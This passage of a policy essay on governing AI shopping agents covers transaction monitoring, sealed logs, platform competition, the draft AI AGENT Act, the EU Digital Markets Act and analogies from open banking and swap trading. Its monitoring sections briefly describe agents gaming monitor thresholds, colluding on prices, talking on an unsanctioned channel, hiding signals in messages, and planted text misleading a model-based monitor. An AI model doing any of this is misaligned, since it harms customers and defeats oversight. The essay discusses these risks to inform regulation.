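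The monitor in the experiment had complete data on two firms. A real monitor would have gaps in its records and many more companies to watch. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Keeping the thresholds secret would make this harder, but then honest companies would not know what might get them fined.

### What stays out of the records

Goodman's doubts about agents' explanations apply to the explanations in any log. An investigator can use the airline's receipt to check an entry saying that the agent paid £195 at 2:14 a.m. But if the model wrote that it chose the airline for its punctuality, the receipt can't confirm that reason.

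A log can still help investigators test whether a particular factor, such as a commission, influenced an agent's purchase. If the log contains exactly what the agent saw, they can rerun the disputed purchase with and without the commission, as a certifier might. The provider would have to keep the old version of the agent working, which may not be possible if another company supplied the model and has since withdrawn it.

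Agents may also communicate outside the monitored channel. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents could hide signals in ordinary messages, so even a complete record of an approved channel might not reveal everything that passed through it.

Agents in several pricing experiments kept prices high without exchanging any messages, so a monitor that found every hidden conversation would still miss some collusion. Prices and sales are harder to conceal than messages, because customers have to see the price they pay. A monitor should therefore look for suspicious prices first, then use messages to help explain them.

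### Too many records to read

People cannot review every purchase on a busy marketplace. If agents made a million purchases a day and each took two minutes to check, the marketplace would need more than 4,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. If software flagged 1% of them for review, about 42 reviewers would be enough.

Monitoring software could apply fixed numerical rules, as the monitor in *Institutional AI* did, or use a language model. A language model could read negotiations and might spot problems that no rule covers, but text planted in a transaction could mislead it. Fixed numerical rules aren't vulnerable to such text, but they detect only the problems their designers expected.

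Reviewers should also check some purchases at random to find out what the software misses. If a fault affects one purchase in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 will probably include at least one affected purchase. But purchases sampled this way reveal little about collusion, since a £200 fare may look normal by itself. To look for it, the monitor could pick a few routes at random and examine every sale on them.

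### Trade secrets and personal lives

Each side's logs may contain its price limits, so neither side will want the other to read its logs. If a badly protected monitor leaked the logs to rival airlines, the leak could also help them coordinate prices and worsen the problem the monitor was meant to solve.

One answer is a sealed log, which the airline keeps itself and in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Every evening, the airline sends the latest hash to the monitor. If the airline later alters Monday's entry, all the hashes that follow change and no longer match those the monitor holds. The monitor therefore doesn't need to ask for the records until it has a reason to investigate.

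A sealed log shows that nobody has changed the records since the airline sent the hash, but the airline could have written false entries or left some out. The monitor also cannot search sealed logs for patterns, so to look for collusion it would need a smaller set of data from every airline, such as the route, time and price of each sale. The negotiations and customers' names could stay sealed.

An independent auditor could instead inspect the full logs at the airline's offices and give the regulator only its conclusions. This would protect trade secrets, but an auditor paid by the airline would have the same conflict of interest as a certifier paid by agent providers. The auditor would also miss patterns across companies unless it audited several of them, in which case it would have to keep each company's secrets from the others.

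Individuals need protection from the monitor as well. The CAT's rules forbid commercial use of its data and do not let private litigants use it. A similar rule for agents' records would stop an insurer from searching them for signs of illness, or a divorce lawyer from searching them for hotel bookings. Officials can also misuse data, and the SEC has asked what controls would stop an official from targeting a person out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". A monitor could require a written reason and a second official's approval for each search that names a person. It could also log these searches for an outside auditor to check.

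Deleting old records limits how much data anyone can steal or misuse. According to regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), the CAT's operators may now delete data after three years. Three years would be long enough to catch a price rise like the one in Danish concrete, which took less than a year.

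## Effects on competition and open access

An approved channel can make a market more or less competitive, depending on who runs it and how much it costs to join. If any honest company can connect its agent on the same terms, a start-up's agent can book flights with the same airlines as a technology giant's. But a channel owner that also sells an agent has a reason to make joining difficult for its competitors.

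### A marketplace with its own agent

Suppose a large marketplace sells flights and also offers travellers a booking agent. Rival agents need the marketplace's access interface to see its fares. The marketplace could give its own agent live prices and give rivals prices that are a minute old, so rivals' bookings often fail. Travellers would probably notice only that the rival agents were unreliable. Using control of a service to favour one's own products on it is called self-preferencing.

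A marketplace can drive out its own agent's rivals even if it charges every agent the same fee. Suppose each agent earns £3 per booking and costs £1.50 to run, and the marketplace charges every agent £2, including its own. An equally efficient rival loses 50p on each booking and has to leave the market. The marketplace's agent also loses 50p on paper, but the £2 stays inside the company, which makes £1.50 overall. The rival would survive if the law limited the fee to the marketplace's cost of serving an agent, which might be a few pence.

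The marketplace can also keep customers because its agent knows their preferences. After two years, the agent has learned that the traveller avoids early flights and will pay extra for legroom, and a rival's agent would have to learn this again. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect this to make an agent harder to leave than a website. A right to export past bookings would make switching a little easier, but some of what the agent has learned may be in notes or settings that another company's agent can't use.

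### What compliance costs small firms

Some approval costs are about the same for every provider. If tests, audits and legal advice cost £500,000 a year, a provider with 10,000 users pays £50 per user, and one with 10 million pays 5p. If both charge each user £30 a year, the large provider spends about 0.2% of that revenue on approval, while the small one loses £20 per user before paying for anything else.

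The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had a similar effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after enforcement began in 2018. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, because websites were more likely to drop the small ones. Sellers that worry about liability for agents might likewise deal only with the two or three best-known providers.

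Small providers could share some of the cost. If 50 of them built on the same open-source agent and split the £500,000 cost of testing the common parts, each would pay £10,000, or £1 per user. Each would still have to test its own additions. Regulators could also demand less of agents that only search, or that can spend no more than £100. Which agents face lighter requirements should depend on what they can do and not just on their provider's size, because a small company's agent can empty a bank account as easily as a large company's.

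### An early standard can outlast a better one

Suppose 10,000 sellers use one protocol and 2,000 of them also use a newer one. A typical user values access at £1 a year per thousand sellers, and values the newer protocol's better security at another £3 a year. The old protocol is worth £10 a year to that user and the new one £5. If all 10,000 sellers used the new protocol, it would be worth £13. No one gains from moving first, even though everyone would gain if they all moved together.

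Software can often escape this trap by supporting both protocols until the better one is widely adopted. A law that approved only the old protocol would prevent this, which is one reason to be wary if China is indeed promoting a single named protocol. Lawmakers could instead specify what a protocol must provide, such as a signed spending limit that the payment provider checks, and accept any protocol that passes a public test. They would need someone to run the test, and sellers might still have to support several protocols.

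### How common rules can help newcomers

If 20 agent providers each need to deal with 50 airlines, a common protocol reduces the number of connections from 1,000 to 70, because each company connects only once. This matters most to a new provider, which would otherwise have to persuade 50 airlines to do technical work for a company they had never heard of.

Approval can also help unknown sellers. Suppose a traveller values a flight at £200 and can buy it from a familiar airline for £180, a gain of £20. An unfamiliar seller offers the same flight for £165, but there is a 10% chance that it will take the money and disappear. The expected gain is then only £15 (0.9 × £200 − £165), so the traveller chooses the familiar airline. If a reliable credential cuts the risk to 2%, the expected gain from the unfamiliar seller rises to £31, and the familiar airline now has to compete with it.

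Rules that forced companies to connect with others have worked before. Goodman cites the US Carterfone decision of 1968, which made telephone monopolies let customers attach other companies' equipment to the network, and later rules that let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) similarly argues that the AI AGENT Act would let start-ups compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms. But agents may behave less predictably than telephones, so the comparison may not fully hold.

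### The platforms' case for exclusion

A marketplace that admits outside agents takes on risks from companies it did not choose. If criminals hijack a popular agent, they could place orders from a million accounts within an hour. The marketplace would have to handle the refunds, and many customers would blame it for the theft. The marketplace also knows its own systems better than a regulator does, and it may have only minutes to respond to an attack.

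Agents can also be expensive to serve. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, by Cameron Pattison and colleagues, cites platforms' reports that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person making the same request. If 5% of a website's customers switched to such agents, its traffic would almost double (0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95) with no increase in sales.

A marketplace spends money on product reviews, search and returns, and recovers some of it from advertisements that an agent may never load. Amazon has also complained that an outside agent gave its customers worse service. A company that spent years earning customers' trust has a fair claim to some control over what happens on its platform. US competition law generally favors this position, since the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies have no general duty to help their competitors.

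Apple (2026) raised similar objections to European plans to open Google's Android phones to rival AI assistants. It warned of privacy and security risks, including accidental audio recording by assistants that listen for a spoken command. Apple has an interest in the outcome because the same law applies to its own phones, but the risks could still be real.

Most of these arguments support controlling agents more than banning them. A marketplace can limit how many pages an agent requests, charge for heavy use and cap what an account can spend in an hour. The advertising argument is harder to address with such controls, because even an agent that behaves perfectly can reduce a marketplace's advertising income.

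### Agents that answer to their users

Kapoor and colleagues worry more about the marketplaces' own agents. They distinguish "platform agents", which serve the company that controls them, from "agent advocates", which serve only their users and could run on users' own computers or a private cloud server. They expect platform agents to win by default, because large companies already have the customers and the data, and can buy or obstruct challengers.

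To prevent this, they want public funding for computing power and for AI models that no platform owns, since a platform could forbid others to use its model in ways that hurt its business. They want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps to make platforms provide interfaces. They also want open protocols, credentials for agents, and independent clearinghouses that would secure transactions and offer some recourse when an agent cheats. Users could tell their agents to deal only with agents that hold certain credentials. This would work much like an approved channel, except that users' choices, rather than a legal ban, would enforce it.

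One objection to moving towards user-controlled agents is that people may prefer platform agents because they are convenient and well supported. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some of the risks they describe would justify the move. That doesn't quite answer the objection, but their main proposals would let people who like a platform's agent keep using it.

They also consider whether agent advocates are feasible. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, a company that starts out serving users may stop doing so, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. They reply that agents can avoid the network effects that made those attempts fail. An agent that compares fares on five marketplaces is useful to its first customer, whereas a new social network is useless until your friends join. This seems right, as long as the marketplaces give the agent access.

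They acknowledge that their proposal does little about criminals' agents or agents that collude. But they say that, with suitable safeguards, agent advocates would be a "pareto improvement", meaning better for some and worse for nobody. Those safeguards matter a lot because it is hard to recall an agent that people run at home.

### A right to delegate, and its limits

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* bases an agent's right of access on what its user is already entitled to do. If a traveller may search an airline's website and buy a ticket, an agent acting for the traveller is exercising that same right and needs no separate permission. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, where blocking the relative also blocks the patient.

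A platform might reply that it can stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, so it should be able to stop them from lending accounts to agents. Pattison and colleagues answer that a friend might otherwise have paid for the service, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer. This is convincing when an agent reads a newspaper for one subscriber, but less so if the company behind the agent keeps the articles and uses them to answer other people's questions. Pattison and colleagues would treat that as exceeding the user's authority, although a newspaper can't easily see what happens to an article after the agent has read it.

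The right to delegate would not be absolute. A platform could restrict agents if the restriction passed three tests:

- It has to be well suited to its stated aim.
- No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
- Its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose an airline finds that some agents reserve seats and never pay. Banning all agents would pass the first test but fail the second, because a £10 deposit would also stop this. The airline could justify the deposit with evidence from past incidents or from safety tests that show a credible way harm could occur. Legitimate aims would include preventing fraud, limiting server costs, protecting other people's privacy, and keeping some places, such as support groups, for humans. Protecting a platform from competition would not count, and protecting its advertising income might not either, because the law already lets people use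 ad blockers.

Allowing safety tests as evidence for excluding an agent is sensible, since nobody should have to wait for serious harm. But determined testers can make almost any current agent misbehave, so a platform that wanted to exclude a rival could probably find grounds. A regulator could ask the platform to run the same tests on its own agent and publish both results. If the two agents failed equally often, security would be a poor reason for excluding only one of them.

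Another objection is that open access would help companies that collect data to train AI models. By one estimate, training scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents at one point in 2025. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms block scrapers, which couldn't show that a user had authorized them. They also take seriously the danger that richer people will have better agents and out-negotiate everyone else. They have no full solution, but argue that platforms' current power over users is itself a serious inequality.

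### What the AI AGENT Act would require of platforms

Warner's June draft would turn much of this into law for large platforms. They would have to provide an interface for registered agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An agent would get no more access than its user has, so the traveller's agent could see the fares the traveller can see but could not demand the airline's sales records.

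A platform could charge a reasonable fee once an agent's requests passed a reasonable threshold. The fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and an agent provider could ask the FTC to review it. This would rule out the £2 booking fee in the earlier example if serving the agent cost only a few pence. Risk is harder to price, though, because a marketplace could argue that the chance of a rare but enormous fraud justifies a high fee, and the FTC would have few past cases to judge that claim against.

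Under the draft, a platform that connects its own agent to its services would have to offer rivals a "functionally equivalent" connection. Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes over what that term means. The FTC could compare the speed, error rates and fares that each agent gets, but two agents might get the same fares while only the platform's own agent can reach a person when a booking goes wrong. The draft also prohibits interface changes that unreasonably undermine outside agents' access, even if the platform did not intend this.

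Suppose a marketplace blocks a start-up's agent for storing customer data insecurely. The marketplace would have to give the start-up its reasons and send the FTC a report, which would become public with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. The start-up would then have 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft marks that number as provisional. The marketplace could keep the agent out until the start-up proved that it met the standard.

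The start-up could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore its access if the marketplace's decision was arbitrary or if the information the marketplace submitted did not support it. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, and the agent would presumably stay blocked in the meantime. If a start-up with 20,000 subscribers lost 5% of its remaining subscribers each week, it would have about 5,300 left after a six-month appeal, and it could go out of business even if it won.

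A platform must give reasons, allow time for repairs and face an appeal only when it blocks an agent under its security and privacy standards. The draft attaches no such duties to the platform's separate power to block an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", so a marketplace could avoid scrutiny by calling the problem fraud. The start-up might still be able to file a general complaint. A better draft would apply the same procedure to both kinds of block, with a short deadline for the FTC and temporary access for agents that pose no immediate danger.

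The bill also assumes that agents will use a separate interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does on Amazon. The bill's guarantees for the new interface would not cover those agents, and platforms would keep whatever legal powers they now have against them.

### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

The EU has a similar law, the Digital Markets Act. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses use to reach customers. Among other things, gatekeepers must let competitors use the same features of an operating system or virtual assistant that their own services use.

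The European Commission has applied this duty to AI assistants on Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have. Only Google's Gemini can now use some of the features that an assistant needs. One is screen automation, which lets an assistant open an app in a hidden window and tap through it as a person would. A binding decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to open 11 such features to rivals free of charge, as the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains. Google has until August 2027 to open most of them, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own spoken commands at once.

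This would let a traveller ask a rival assistant to book a flight in an airline's app. But the decision applies to Google and the phone, and does not bind the airline or cover the shops that people reach through the phone. The AI AGENT Act would also apply to those shops if they were large enough.

Five of the 11 features, including screen automation and access to data stored by other apps, are sensitive enough that Google may restrict them to certified assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that Google would define the detailed criteria, approve any outside certifiers and choose the body that hears appeals. Some criteria are also vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which competitors benefit. According to *Keeping the Gate*, the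 most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

In the EU, a rival assistant will get an answer within four weeks of applying, compared with up to 180 days for a registration in the US draft. But the European applicant may have to deal with its main competitor, while the American one would deal with the FTC or an independent certifier. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, suggests a compromise in which every assistant would get ordinary access to apps, and deeper access would depend on certification under the EU's general cybersecurity law. This would make it harder for Google to set requirements that exclude its competitors.

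*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the economics think tank Bruegel, calls the Commission's April draft well targeted. The paper predates the final version, which added the certification scheme, so its praise doesn't cover that scheme. Google has challenged the Android decision and a second decision, on sharing search data, at the EU's General Court. According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google argues that the decisions would weaken privacy and create security risks.

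The law's wider record is mixed. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts seven gatekeepers and seven non-compliance investigations. Two investigations led to fines, of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, neither over interoperability. One closed after Apple changed its practices, and four were still open in April 2026. The review credits the law with helping more than 40 companies use new ways to transfer customers' data and letting new messaging services connect to WhatsApp. The Commission was assessing its own work, and its examples show that companies are using their new rights but don't show whether prices have fallen or quality has improved.

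Enforcement has also been slow. Google's duty to open Android took full effect in March 2024, so rivals will have waited almost three and a half years for most of the features in the July decision. AI assistants may be very different by then. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that many respondents wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing explicitly, but the Commission chose to focus on enforcing existing duties.

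### Open banking

Banks and budgeting apps have already had an argument much like the one over shopping agents. The apps used to ask customers for their bank passwords, log in as them and copy what appeared on the screen. Banks said this was unsafe, the app companies replied that banks were protecting themselves from competition, and both were partly right.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive gave licensed firms a right to access customers' bank accounts with the customer's consent. A firm identifies itself with a digital certificate and uses the bank's interface, and the bank can't charge for basic access. The UK's competition authority also ordered the nine largest banks to build and pay for a common standard, after finding in 2016 that only 3% of personal customers changed banks each year.

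The UK system opened in January 2018, but five of the nine banks were late. It took two years to reach a million users, then passed 10 million in 2024 and 15 million in July 2025, according to Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standard. Payments rose from about 130 million in 2023 to 224 million in 2024. Some of these users only paid a tax bill through a link and may never have heard of open banking, so the figures are weak evidence about competition between banks.

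*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2025), by Tania Babina and colleagues, offers better evidence on that. They identified 49 countries with open banking policies and found that more financial technology firms entered the market after governments adopted such policies. In their model, customers who share data can get cheaper credit, but those who value their privacy may pay more, as may travellers who don't disclose their price limits.

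Banks had little reason to make free interfaces work well. Some made customers log in twice or type in long account numbers. Customers also had to renew an app's access with their bank every 90 days, and many didn't bother. The EU let banks choose among several technical standards. The Commission's 2023 evaluation put the one-off cost of building the interfaces at about €2.2 billion.

Both systems are now changing. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on new rules that prohibit specific obstacles and give customers a dashboard for managing permissions. A 2025 British law lets ministers set permanent rules for open banking and extend similar schemes to other industries. British firms have also been working to expand a type of payment close to what a shopping agent needs, in which the customer sets limits once and a company then collects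 varying amounts within them.

Rules for shopping agents could borrow several features of open banking. Certificates are better than shared passwords because a bank can see which firm is connecting and cut off that firm without locking out the customer. European rules require banks to provide an interface that works as well as their own websites. Unless a bank has an exemption, licensed firms can use its website if the interface fails, as long as they identify themselves. A similar rule for marketplaces would discourage them from offering agents a slow or incomplete interface.

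Open banking rules also normally require the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank then recovers the money from the payment firm if that firm was at fault. The AI AGENT Act has no equivalent rule, although customers would probably care more about a quick refund than about most of the duties it imposes.

Other features of open banking would be harder to copy. Most bank accounts contain the same few kinds of information, so it is fairly easy to write one standard for balances and payments, but flights, kettles and home repairs have little in common. Open banking firms also mostly run software that does the same thing each time, so a licence is a better guide to their future behaviour than it would be to an AI agent's. Marketplaces have more to lose than banks, because an agent that ignores advertisements and recommendations threatens their main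 way of influencing what people buy.

### Moving swaps onto regulated venues

US rules on interest-rate swaps come closer to a full channel requirement. In a typical swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that changes with the market. Customers used to arrange these deals privately with a dealer, often by phone, and couldn't easily tell whether they had a good price.

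After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required traders to use regulated venues for many standard swaps, and the rule took effect for the first interest-rate swaps in February 2014. A customer could use an open order book or request quotes from at least two firms at first, and later at least three. The venues had to give eligible traders impartial access.

Evangelos Benos, Richard Payne and Michalis Vasios studied the rule's effects in *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (2020). For the contracts it affected most, measures of liquidity, including trading costs, improved by 12–19% relative to a comparison group. They attribute this mainly to stronger competition between dealers. A compulsory channel can therefore lower costs, at least if it makes sellers compete for each customer.

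A marketplace could also counter agents' preference for first offers by requiring them to collect three quotes before buying, at almost no cost. This wouldn't help on a route with only one airline, and on a route with two or three, they might already have learned to keep their fares high.

A rule for shopping agents would be harder to make work than the swap rule, which applied mostly to professional traders and to standard contracts, for which price was nearly all that mattered. Traders could keep customised swaps off the venues. By the same logic, lawmakers might start with agents that buy standard goods in bulk, such as fuel or printer paper, and leave agents that arrange holidays and home repairs until later.

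Anonymity also helped competition. Some venues used to reveal the two traders' names to each other after an anonymous deal, which discouraged firms other than dealers from taking part. In 2020 the US regulator banned the practice for swaps that go through a clearing house, a company that stands between the two sides and guarantees the deal. These traders don't need each other's names because the clearing house bears the risk. An agent marketplace that guaranteed payment and delivery could likewise let buyers and sellers stay anonymous to each other.

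In finance, a clearinghouse can become very hard to avoid while doing only one job, because traders save money by keeping their deals in one place. One London company, LCH, clears most of the world's centrally cleared interest-rate swaps. This casts doubt on the view of Kapoor and colleagues, who think that because clearinghouses for agents would do only one job, they would not become the new platforms. A clearinghouse for agents might need the same duties of fair access as the marketplaces it was supposed to replace.

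Some dealers also avoided the US rule. Benos and colleagues found that euro swap trading between dealers moved from the United States to Europe, which is consistent with dealers trying to keep their market power. The dealers could move easily because they already had offices in both places. An agent provider could move even more easily by renting servers in another country.
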